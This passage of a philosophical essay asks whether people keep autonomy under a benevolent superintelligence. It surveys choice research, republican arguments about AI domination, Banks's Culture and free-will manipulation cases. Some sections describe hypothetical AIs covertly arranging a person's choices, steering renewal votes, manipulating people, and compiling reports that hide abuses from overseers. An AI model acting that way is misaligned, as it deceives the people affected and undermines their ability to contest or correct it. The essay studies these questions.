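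A defender of the proposal can point out that people didn't choose the present background rules, such as ageing, either. But nobody decided on those rules, whereas the AI would have considered and rejected alternatives. If the AI forbids suicide, a person who wants to die can reasonably ask why, and calling the ban a background rule would be a poor answer.

People could have a procedure for changing the rules, as many countries have for their constitutions. This would give them some of the fundamental choices the reader wanted, but would make the rules less stable. If the rules were easy to change, people would have trouble planning around them and would put a lot of effort into lobbying for exceptions. If the rules were very difficult to change, most people would live under rules they had no realistic chance of altering. An amendment might also remove a minority's protections, so the AI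 would have to decide which rules people could amend.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a later LessWrong post, describes a way for the AI to consult people about such matters without influencing them. The AI would consider a large number of possible life histories for each person and set aside those in which something rewrites the person's brain. Many of the remaining histories would contain no superintelligence. The person's decisions across these histories would count as legitimately their own, including decisions about how to interpret and combine the results. The AI couldn't make these decisions for them, because its help would change the decisions it was trying to discover.

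If this worked, the rules would come from people rather than from the AI's own preferences. But Ruth would not remember deciding anything, because the decisions would have been made in histories the AI imagined. The reader who asked for fundamental choices might reply that he wanted to make them himself, in his actual life.

### Whether people do better when they choose

Yudkowsky's claim that people are happier when they steer their own lives is broader than what psychologists have mostly tested. In the usual experiment, some people make a choice within a task and others get no choice. In a 1978 experiment, for example, some participants picked three puzzles out of six, and the others were given the puzzles that the first group had picked. Those who had chosen their puzzles spent more time on puzzles afterwards, when they were free to stop.

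*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies of this kind. It measured effects by d, the difference in standard deviations between people with a choice and people without one. Choice increased intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something for its own sake, by 0.30. If motivation follows a bell curve, the average person with a choice was more motivated than about 62% of those without one, compared with 50% if choice had no effect. Effort rose by 0.22, performance by 0.32 and people's sense of their own competence by 0.59. The effect on later learning was 0.10, which could have been due to chance.

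These figures are probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. The effect on motivation was 0.41 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones. When Patall and colleagues corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, their overall estimate fell to between 0.21 and 0.24. Only one study measured satisfaction, the outcome closest to Yudkowsky's claim about happiness, and it found an effect of 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

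Trivial choices had the largest effect on motivation. Choosing something that made no difference to the task, such as the music for an exercise class, increased motivation by 0.59, whereas choosing which activity to do increased it by only 0.16. Choice had no effect when people also received a separate reward. These results are a problem for the better-rules proposal because, if trivial choices motivate people most, an AI could arrange Ruth's career, let her choose the music in her office and still provide most of the measured benefit.

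A newer experiment, *Autonomy in learning* (Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering, 2026), tested whether it matters that a choice has the expected result. It showed 55 people pairs of object names. They either chose a name or had to accept the computer's selection, and then saw a picture to remember. In some rounds the picture always matched the selected name, and in others it matched only half the time. People confidently and correctly recognised 84.3% of the pictures after choosing, compared with 76.6% after accepting the computer's selection. (The planned analysis, which also counted unsure answers, gave similar results.) This gives some support to both sides, since choosing helped more when the picture always matched the name, but still helped when the match was random and the choice had little influence on the outcome.

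Pressure to choose a particular option also seems to matter. Patall and colleagues describe experiments from 2006 in which people who chose freely did better on a later task than those whom the experimenters had subtly pressed towards one option. This counts against an AI that nudges people noticeably, but it is not evidence either way about an AI that arranges a choice so smoothly that nobody feels any pressure.

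The evidence that having a choice helps people learn physical skills is much weaker than it once appeared. In a typical study, people practised throwing tennis balls with their weaker hand. Some chose when to get feedback, and each of the others got it on the same schedule as one of those who chose. In *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) combined results from 2,061 people and at first found a benefit of 0.44, on much the same scale as d. It fell to 0.107 after they corrected for selective publication, and they concluded from all their analyses that the benefit was not currently distinguishable from zero. *Providing choice of feedback affects perceived choice but does not affect performance* found that people who could choose how they received feedback felt they had more choice, but their performance and mood were no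 better.

Schools might offer better evidence, since children spend years in them. *Providing choice enhances reading motivation* cites a large study that followed children over time and found that those who felt their teachers supported their autonomy had more intrinsic motivation. But keen pupils may notice more opportunities to choose. The paper also describes a programme in which children aged eight and nine chose their own topics and books, and became more motivated to read. The programme changed several things at once, so *The effects of manipulating choice on children's enjoyment and performance* does not accept it as clear evidence about choice alone, and describes the evidence on choice in general as thin and sometimes inconsistent.

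None of these studies comes close to testing whether Ruth would be happier if she ran her own life. The experiments give modest support to the idea that choosing motivates people, and very little to the idea that people need their choices to have large effects. But Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't depend entirely on this evidence. A person can want to run her own life even if it makes her no happier, just as she can want to know an unpleasant truth.

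Not everyone wants to make every choice alone. In one of the studies that Patall and colleagues included, white American children spent far longer on an activity when they made the choices themselves than when anyone else did. Asian American children spent the most time when someone close to them chose, less when they chose themselves, and the least when someone unimportant to them chose. A world with good rules could accommodate both groups, because people could make a decision themselves or leave it to someone they trusted.

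People could also leave their choices to the AI. A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* expected people to lose their free will by deferring to the AI and never learning to decide for themselves. Rules against meddling would not prevent this, because Ruth would be asking for the AI's help. If it told her which job to take, it would be choosing her career, and if it refused, it would be withholding help she wanted. It could give everyone the same general information about careers and let them decide, but this would do little to help Ruth with her own decision.

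## The objection that people under a benevolent AI are still not free

An AI that set good rules and otherwise left people alone would let Ruth choose between the hospital and the boatyard, but it would also be able to stop her. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this ability makes her unfree even if the AI never uses it. If he is right, people could solve the alignment problem completely and still lose their freedom.

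Sparrow draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. Republicans think a slave is unfree even when his master lets him do as he likes. He goes to market only because his master doesn't mind, and he has to spend much of his life making sure that doesn't change. Many people instead think of freedom as the absence of interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On that view, the slave is free for as long as his master leaves him alone. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper that applies republican ideas to AI, gives several names for the slave's condition, including alien control and arbitrary power. The most common is domination.

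### Sparrow's argument

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. He gives the example of a rider who lets the reins hang loose, so that the horse goes where it likes, but only as long as this suits the rider.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow and first sets out his argument in steps, roughly as follows.

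1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. People worry about a superintelligence's aims because they expect nobody could stop it. If its aims are good, people will live well, but only because the AI wants them to. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that people might survive only because the computers allowed it, and that with luck the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that a dog with a kind owner and the run of the house is still a pet. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI research may lead to superintelligence has a strong reason to want the research stopped.

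Domination differs from total determination, in which the AI selects what people do. Ruth might choose her job herself, within slack that the AI will always respect, and the AI would still dominate her because it could withdraw that slack. Sparrow's objection is therefore most serious for the proposal that an AI should set the rules, since that proposal assumes an AI that can overrule everyone. The objection is weaker in a world of many limited services, where people might lose influence without having a ruler.

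### When power is not arbitrary

Republicans don't object to all power. The government takes part of Ruth's salary in tax whether she likes it or not, and Pettit doesn't think this has to make her unfree. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary if whoever interferes can do so at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. A kindly master does consider his slave's interests, but nothing forces him to. In later work Pettit described the same fault differently, saying that interference dominates people when they have no control over it.

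A government can pass this test if its citizens can contest what it does. They can challenge a tax in court, argue against it in public, vote the government out and, as a last resort, overthrow it. As an everyday test, Pettit also suggests asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Ruth can probably do this with a tax inspector. She would find it harder with even a polite AI that could close the boatyard and empty her bank account.

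Being right about Ruth's interests would not help the AI pass Pettit's test, because he counts a paternalist who imposes a better view of someone's interests as clearly a dominator. Consulting her would not be enough either if she could do nothing when the AI stopped asking. Yudkowsky's CEV seems to fail for the same reason. It would follow people's interests very closely, and there might be a chance to veto it before launch, but after that nobody could contest its reading of those interests.

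### An AI that could not want to interfere

Defenders of negative liberty, such as the philosopher Ian Carter, can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without the idea of domination. They can say that the master may change his mind and start interfering. If there is a 1% chance of this each day, the slave has about a one in forty chance of getting through a year without interference. But if a Friendly AI's aims were good and could never change, the chance of wrongful interference would be zero, and on this view Ruth would have lost nothing.

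Sparrow replies that the AI could still interfere if it wanted to, and that this is enough for domination. People would be free only if the AI were unable to want to interfere. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that something with hardwired desires would be an agent at all. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being agents.

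Suppose somebody does build the limit. Ruth then escapes the worst part of the slave's position, which is that a human master may lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to someone crueller. But she still has no control over the AI. If anyone had control, it was the people who fixed its aims. If they made a mistake about what is good for her, she can't correct it, and the more securely they fixed the aims, the longer the mistake will last. Fixed aims therefore protect her against betrayal but don't give her the control Pettit asks for.

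Luck argues mainly by comparing the AI with God. God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him from power, so by Sparrow's reasoning people should hope that God does not exist. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well as to the AI. Anyone who wants God to exist therefore has to reject one of the premises. Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described, since human rulers are easily corrupted.

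A convinced republican can accept the result and be glad if there is no God. The cases also differ because nobody has to decide whether to create God, whereas a company that built a superintelligence would place everyone else under a power they had not agreed to.

### Contesting or removing the AI

People might avoid domination by keeping the right to overrule the AI or switch it off. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal right is not enough, because people must also have the abilities needed to use it. Ruth can't object that a decision is arbitrary unless she can tell that it is. Rost thinks theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, and that nobody examined this assumption because it had always been true.

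Rost tests a superintelligence with limited authority against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might deal with two of these by keeping the AI's authority within its limits and making the arrangement resilient. The other two failures are that the AI couldn't give citizens reasons they could follow and that it would dominate them. Rost thinks these need new political theory.

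Rost also expects the usual checks on power to weaken together. Suppose a court, a parliament and a newspaper each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an abuse. One abuse in eight will escape all three. But if all three rely on the same report from the AI, and the report leaves out half the abuses, half will escape.

People do control experts whose reasoning they can't follow, though. A patient who doesn't understand surgery can find out how many of a surgeon's other patients recovered, and dismiss the surgeon on that basis. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can sometimes judge this from the authority's record. They could judge an AI this way if they can see its results for themselves, such as whether their children fall ill, but the method works badly if they rely on statistics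 that the AI compiles.

A cruder safeguard, requiring even less understanding, would be for the AI's authority to lapse every ten years unless a majority voted to renew it. Nobody would need a reason for voting no. But the vote would mean little if the AI could steer it, or if people depended on the AI so heavily that they were afraid to refuse. And if the AI were strong enough to ignore the result, it would comply only because it wanted to. People would then be relying on the AI's aims again, though an aim of respecting the vote would give them much more control than ordinary kindness does.

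### Freedom weighed against other goods

Luck's solution is to reject the first premise, at least if it means that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every civilisation that might threaten it. In one, the AI can never act against human interests, and the plan succeeds. In the other, the AI prevents it. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity. He would settle for "optimal" freedom, which is as much as people can have while something well-intentioned can still stop them when that is right.

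Luck supports this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's account of parents, who can't care for their children properly without dominating them. The comparison is weaker than the example of the two futures, as Luck partly admits, because adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Children also grow up, and their parents' power over them ends. Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right sort of dominator.

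A better reply may be that people already have many masters. If a Friendly AI guaranteed everyone a home and an income, Ruth could leave a bullying employer, and a wife could leave a violent husband. Pettit thinks that domination comes in degrees, so a republican can ask whether one very powerful master who almost never interferes is worse than several weaker ones who often do. For someone living under a dictatorship, the answer may well be no. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to be an AI's pets, though he would call that a threat rather than a promise.

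Other people think freedom is only a means to getting what is good for them. They want to make their own decisions because this usually works, but they would happily defer to something that reliably knew better. An airline passenger who can't fly a plane doesn't resent the pilot for controlling it.

The pilot, however, answers to an airline and the courts, and the flight ends. A superintelligence's control might be permanent even if its benevolence was not. Those who see freedom as a means can object that this just denies that the AI is benevolent. But people have to decide whether to build it before they can be sure it will be benevolent. Unless that is certain, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep the power to change her mind, just as she has a reason to insure a house she doesn't expect to burn down.

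Deferring to an AI is also different from living under its rule. As Rost recounts, the philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert should be the boss. Ruth's doctor knows more about her heart than she does, but still has no right to lock up her cigarettes. If Ruth always took the AI's advice but could stop whenever she liked, she would be deferring to its better judgment without being ruled by it. The view that freedom is only a means is therefore a good argument for a superintelligent adviser but a weaker one for a superintelligent ruler, which would also rule people who value freedom for its own sake.

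### Three complaints about the Culture

Iain M. Banks's novels about a society called the Culture are a useful test of this objection, because the AIs in them are mostly kind and the people are mostly happy. Nobody needs money. People stay healthy for about four hundred years, and glands in their heads supply pleasant drugs on request. Superintelligences called Minds run the great ships and artificial worlds where people live. Readers who find this future disturbing have at least three reasons.

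One form of the objection is that people are dominated, since no ordinary human in the Culture could stop a Mind from doing what it wanted. In *Excession* (1996), a Mind breaks a strong taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission. The other Minds give it an insulting nickname and let it carry on. Whatever protection people have depends on what the Minds think of one another.

Yudkowsky's complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is that the Minds make people's actions less significant. He compared the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children defeat a witch with the help of Aslan, a talking lion who could have done it without them. He thought Narnia would be better without Aslan, and that the Culture had the same problem with its Minds. He imagined a reader replying that the real fault is the Minds' meddling, which laws could prevent, but said he meant something else.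 If people could have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around "to usurp the role of main character", he expected they might prefer it. The Culture's citizens justify their easy lives by helping less advanced societies, but a Mind could do that work faster and better.

A commenter hoped that people would still be useful through trade. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, but the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person makes widgets and trades them for gadgets. But another commenter pointed out that people are made of matter that could be used to build more Minds. If a Mind makes far more from the same resources, it is more efficient to have Minds make everything.

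Yudkowsky did not want to forbid greater minds forever. He wanted existing people to grow more intelligent at a pace that was good for them, and then decide what other beings to create. Until then, a superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, so that it wouldn't be a new character in the story. One reader objected that somebody would want to grow much faster than everyone else and would then overshadow them as a Mind would. To prevent this, the AI would have to hold that person back.

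The remaining complaint is that the Minds manipulate people. They designed the Culture's language, Marain, partly to influence how people think. In *The Player of Games* (1988), they send Gurgeh, a champion game player, to a cruel empire without telling him that they mean to use him to bring it down. A machine goes with him and watches for changes in his character when he stops speaking Marain. A suspicious reader may also notice how alike the Culture's citizens are. Anyone could raise an enormous family or found a dangerous sect, yet hardly anyone does. The Minds might have arranged this through propaganda or genetic changes, but people might also become milder when they have nothing to fear. Banks also needed a stable society to write about, so its stability is weak evidence of a hidden plan.

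Any of these complaints can be true without the others. A hidden AI that never interfered would dominate Ruth without making her any less important at the boatyard. Machines under complete human control wouldn't dominate her, but they might keep the accounts so well that nobody needed her. An adviser she could dismiss at any time might still manipulate her, and whether she would be choosing freely is a separate question. A working off switch would prevent domination but wouldn't help someone who felt unnecessary.

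### Whether anything could make up for lost autonomy

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Its advice about work, food and love is so good that people can either follow it or decide for themselves and do worse. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's money and life. The singer Britney Spears spent thirteen years under one, and told a judge in 2021 that she just wanted her life back. Krook assumes that losing autonomy is a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

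Krook defends this assumption with the example of the happy slave. American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. His reply undermines the slaveholders' claim, but it doesn't establish Krook's assumption. If the slaves were miserable, they never received the supposed reward, so their case can't show that a real one would have been too small. The example of Spears's conservatorship has the same weakness, because she and her supporters denied that it was good for her.

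If the assumption means that autonomy outweighs any amount of anything else, it is too strong. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing autonomy would then justify refusing a cure for every disease. Disease also takes away autonomy, because people who die of it can no longer make choices. Someone who cared only about autonomy might still let an AI make some decisions in exchange for another fifty years of making the rest.

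Krook's claim is more plausible if it is about losing autonomy altogether, because it is hard to say whose life a person would be living if she decided nothing in it. But people give up parts of their autonomy all the time. Krook cites insurance data showing that Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. A person who stops driving for that reason has not lost much. Krook worries about what comes next, such as a car that won't take its passenger to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. That would be a real loss, but the passenger could avoid it by deciding for herself whether to go and leaving only the driving to the car.

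His point about skills is more convincing. People who stop making decisions may become unable to make them, and then couldn't take control back even if the AI offered it. The evidence so far is thin. Krook cites a survey of 319 people by Microsoft researchers, in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking when they used it at work. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show that the AI caused the difference. If the effect is real, it makes Rost's problem worse, because people would be losing the judgement they need to contest the AI's decisions.

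### Whether research should stop

Luck compares Sparrow's conclusion to refusing to board a plane. If the best outcome passengers can hope for is a hijacking that everyone survives, they can decide to stay home without working out the odds of a crash. As Luck notes, this assumes that staying home is no worse than flying. Going without a superintelligence may be worse for people who are dying of something it could cure, and they have as much claim to be heard as people who fear a master.

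A ban would also need an enforcer, and a body able to stop AI research everywhere would have considerable power over people. But its members would be human, so others could understand what they were doing and remove them. According to Rost, the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, and more than 133,000 people have signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, that calls for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. Rost supports preparing for both outcomes, since efforts to prevent unsafe superintelligence could fail and people would then need a way to govern it.

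## Whether a choice that was foreseen and arranged is still free

Suppose the hospital offers Ruth a promotion, she thinks about it for a week, and she turns down the boatyard. She later learns that a Friendly AI, knowing she would accept, prompted the hospital to make the offer because the AI preferred the future in which she stayed. Nobody lied to her or threatened her, and the promotion was real. She might still object that the choice was the AI's, not hers, because it selected her circumstances knowing what she would choose.

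The words "and not hers" need a separate argument, because a decision can have more than one author. If Ruth's brother persuades her to take the boatyard job with reasons she finds good, he contributed to the decision, but it is still hers. The objection is also narrower than the complaint about domination, since it concerns a choice the AI actually arranged, not its general power over her.

### The older worry about physics

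People worried about free will long before anyone imagined a superintelligence. Determinism is the view that, given the past and the laws of nature, only one future is possible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the classic argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, earlier causes make every human action necessary, so nobody could have acted otherwise, and free will requires being able to act otherwise.

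Incompatibilists think free will is impossible if determinism is true. Some of them conclude that nobody is free. Others, called libertarians (unrelated to the political term), think people are free and determinism is false. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. They judge this by how the person came to act, for example whether she acted on desires she endorses and would have responded to good reasons for doing something else. Ruth's week of thinking would pass this test even if physics determined her decision.

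Unlike physics, the AI aimed for Ruth to stay. A compatibilist who is untroubled by determinism can therefore still object to what the AI did.

Philosophers usually discuss freedom together with moral responsibility, so most of their examples are about whether a killer deserves blame. Ruth has done nothing wrong, but she may similarly wonder whether she deserves credit for her career and whether she can regard it as her own doing.

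### A controller who never has to act

In the 1960s most philosophers accepted that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done something else. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this is false. In his first example, a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys, the threat explains what he did, and he isn't responsible. But if he acts purely on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought he is fully responsible, even though the threat would have moved him if he had decided differently.

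An objector could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example to remove that option. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather stay hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones will decide not to do it, he will make Jones decide to do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened as it would have without Black.

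An AI that stands ready to intervene is in Black's position. Suppose it wants Ruth to work at the boatyard and would raise the boatyard's offer if she were going to refuse, but it foresees that she will accept the offer as it is. By Frankfurt's reasoning, she is as responsible for taking the job as she would be if the AI did not exist. But Frankfurt also accepted that what Jones does "is not up to him". All that is up to Jones is whether he does it on his own or because Black made him. So the AI may have settled where Ruth works even though she went there for her own reasons. Someone who believes in total determination can therefore still hold that people are responsible for what they do.

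Critics answer that Jones did have an alternative. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given that sign. Frankfurt's own example was a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before one decision and never before the other. Jones doesn't choose to twitch, so the twitch is a poor basis for his freedom. An AI that predicted Ruth's decision in March might not need any sign in May. It would have predicted something else only if she had been a different person in March, which she can't change in May.

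Frankfurt's verdict depends on Black making no difference, and an AI that already runs the railways and heats Ruth's kitchen would find that condition hard to meet. Even if it left this decision alone, it could still shape her circumstances in many other ways, and nobody could say what she would have done without it.

### Pereboom's four cases

A different argument starts from cases in which someone does intervene. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagined four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes all four.

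1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish. Otherwise he would not have decided to kill White.
2. Plum's manipulators programmed him in advance to behave as they intended.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquired these tendencies through ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

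Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four cases. He acts on desires he endorses, and he would have responded to other reasons if they had been strong enough. Yet many people feel that he isn't responsible in the case with the button. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next affects Plum's responsibility, so he isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision each time. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he also thinks the main libertarian alternative conflicts with physics, concludes that people lack this sort of free will, and expects them to live well without it.

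An AI that changed Ruth's desires with a drug would resemble the neuroscientists. If it ran her schools so that she grew up devoted to hospitals, it would resemble the selfish society. The promotion doesn't closely resemble either case, because it changed what Ruth could have without changing Ruth herself.

Pereboom's argument does little to support someone who blames the AI for making Ruth unfree. If he is right, she would not have chosen freely in the ordinary world either, so the AI did not take away her freedom. Someone who blames the AI needs a relevant difference between an arranged choice and an ordinary one, which many compatibilists have been trying to find.

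### Mele's zygote

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, the manipulation happens before the person exists. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She creates a fertilised egg in a woman, knowing that it will grow into a man named Ernie who will bring about the event. Diana does nothing more, and nobody tampers with Ernie's mind, but many people think he isn't responsible for what he does.

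An AI that only sets starting conditions, such as laws and schools, resembles Diana if it picks them to produce Ruth's choice. If it picks them for other reasons, it is more like a goddess who wanted Mary to have a healthy child and foresaw what that child, Ernie, would do, but did not select his act.

John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, replies in *Zygote Argument Remixed* with the example of an ordinary couple, John and Mary. Fischer thinks that even if they conceive Ernie with a precise plan for what he will do thirty years later, their plan is irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible. This is convincing for real parents, who have little power to make such a plan come true, but Diana has that power. She would have made a different zygote if this one would have grown into a man who acted differently.

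Mickelson offers another explanation, that Ernie is unfree because he did not create himself. This explanation does not depend on deterministic laws. It also applies to everyone who has ever lived, so on this account an AI would not make Ruth any less free.

### Accepting that the manipulated person is free

Some compatibilists give the hard-line reply that Plum and Ernie may well be responsible. Michael McKenna defends it in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), starting from the ordinary Plum of the fourth case. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should leave the matter open. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, she should also leave it open for the Plum with the button. Pereboom's steps show at most that the four Plums are all responsible or all not responsible, and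 people can reason from the fourth case to the first as well as from the first to the fourth.

Hard-liners also appeal to real changes that people neither foresee nor control, such as those some new parents and religious converts report. Few would say that a convert's later kindness is not her own. Frankfurt went further than most. He imagined a devil with a neurologist's skills, and saw no reason to deny that a person could act freely if the devil gave him a stable character and then left him alone. He agreed that someone whose mind the devil kept altering would not be free. On Frankfurt's view, everyone on Earth might be free even if an AI had designed them all.

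Other versions concede more. McKenna suggests that a manipulated person is responsible for the act but not for the character behind it, whereas ordinary people can be responsible for both. Others think Plum is less to blame because refraining was harder for him than for most people. Fischer thinks people who excuse Plum are noticing his lack of autonomy, which Fischer says responsibility doesn't require. That answer would be more useful to a court than to Ruth, who can accept that she is responsible for staying at the hospital and still mind that something else was running her life.

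### Looking for a difference

Compatibilists who think the manipulated person is unfree have to explain how he differs from everyone else. A popular answer is that the manipulators bypassed his capacities for reasoning and judgement. Mele contrasts Chuck, who deliberately made himself cruel over many years, with Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. One night psychologists replace Sally's values with Chuck's, and the next day she calmly plans and carries out the murder of a neighbour. Sally and Chuck now have similar values, but many people would blame only Chuck. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the capacities that matter on this view, including the abilities to assess, endorse and sustain one's own values. Sally had no chance to use these capacities on her new values before they took effect.

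The problem remains even when the manipulators mean well. If the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's values and he began doing charitable work, many people would give him no credit for it. If a Friendly AI rewired people to be generous, there would be the same doubt about whether the generosity was their own.

Randomness doesn't remove the worry about manipulation either. In a variation, a woman with implanted values wakes up wanting to kill, and until the last moment nothing determines whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first. Many people would still excuse her, which suggests that this worry is separate from the worry about determinism.

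The arranged promotion didn't bypass Ruth's judgment, since she judged a real offer by her own standards. But Diana didn't bypass Ernie's capacities either, because he had none when she did her work, so if his case is troubling, there must be another explanation. In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Stephen Kearns raises a dilemma for the argument based on Ernie's case. If being manipulated is what makes Ernie unfree, then ordinary people in a deterministic world differ from him in the relevant way, because they aren't manipulated. If it isn't, the argument should work just as well without a manipulator, and Kearns thinks it doesn't.

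Unlike ordinary causes, planners can adjust, like the AI that tops up everyone's earnings to a million dollars. If a chance promotion had not tempted Ruth, she would have left. A determined AI would have tried a better office, or an old friend on the same corridor, until she stayed, so her own tastes would hardly have mattered. But an AI that prompted one good offer and would have let her refuse it is not so different from her brother.

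This can't explain every case. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, whose values change overnight as Sally's did, but because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be reacting to a planner, because there isn't one. But if the hospital promotes Ruth only because her boss has retired, with no AI arranging it, and she stays, nobody thinks she is any less free. So if something is wrong with the arranged promotion, it comes from the AI's part in it.

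The AI's secrecy may be part of what is wrong. If Ruth would have refused the promotion had she known where it came from, the AI's plan relied on her ignorance. She has less to complain about if she would have accepted it anyway.

### A planner who knows what people would freely do

Christian theologians faced a similar difficulty, because they believed both that God governs everything that happens and that people act freely. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, tried to reconcile these beliefs by distinguishing three kinds of divine knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Providence* gives examples of two. God's natural knowledge covers logical and conceptual truths, such as that no bachelor is married. His free knowledge covers facts that depend on his will as creator, such as that tigers exist.

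Molina placed middle knowledge between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* describes it as God's knowledge, before he decides anything, of what each person would freely do in any circumstances. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molinism* (1998) notes that Molina meant "freely" in a strongly libertarian sense, so nothing would determine Ruth's answer to the promotion. God would know that she would freely stay if the hospital offered it, and he could then decide whether to create a world in which it made the offer.

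Molina's account closely resembles the argument from policies. Middle knowledge corresponds to h(p), what people would do under each policy, and the decision to create a particular world corresponds to choosing q. But Molina's version doesn't assume determinism, so if he is right, a planner can arrange a choice that nothing caused.

Such a planner would have great power even if it never interfered with anyone's will. Suppose Ruth has a 30% chance of freely accepting the boatyard job in any given set of circumstances, independent of what she would do in the others. A planner who can't foresee her answers would succeed 30% of the time. One who knows her answers in advance and can choose among ten sets of circumstances would have a 97% chance of finding one in which she accepts. She would be free to refuse in any of them, but that would rarely stop the planner.

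The planner still can't choose how Ruth would answer. If she would refuse in all ten, the planner must either give up or stop leaving the decision to her. Molinists can therefore say that she contributes something that limits even what God can arrange.

A superintelligence would not have middle knowledge in this sense, because it would have to predict Ruth's choice from causes such as her habits and the state of her brain. If nothing determined her choice, it could work out only how likely she was to stay. Critics doubt that even God could know more, since it is hard to see what would make it true, before Ruth existed, that she would freely stay. Libertarians therefore have a better defence against an AI than against Molina's God, but only if human choices are undetermined, and by enough to make them hard to predict.

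A planner would also be in an awkward position to blame people. De Marco and Cyr discuss an argument by the philosopher Patrick Todd, who imagines God creating a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will murder a man. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie, and Todd concludes that Ernie isn't blameworthy at all. One critic replied that blame from God seems more wrong here than blame from other people, which suggests that the problem is God's role. Similarly, if an AI chose rules knowing that a certain clerk would steal under them, the clerk's victims could reasonably blame him, but it would be strange for the AI to do so.

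### How people judge manipulated agents

Arguments from manipulation usually start from the feeling that the victim is unfree, and psychologists have tested what produces that feeling. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) gave 240 people a story about Bill, who kills a woman named Mrs White after careful thought. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his childhood so that he would want Mrs White dead. The rest read that Dr Z had planned this, but another family adopted Bill first and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Of those who read that Dr Z had raised Bill, 36% agreed that he killed of his own free will, compared with 91% of those who read that Dr Z had done nothing.

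Another 120 people read the version in which Dr Z raised Bill. An added paragraph said that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will. Sripada concluded that people mostly object to damage, such as false information or a conflict with the person's true self. In the first study, beliefs about such damage statistically accounted for 82% of the difference between the two stories.

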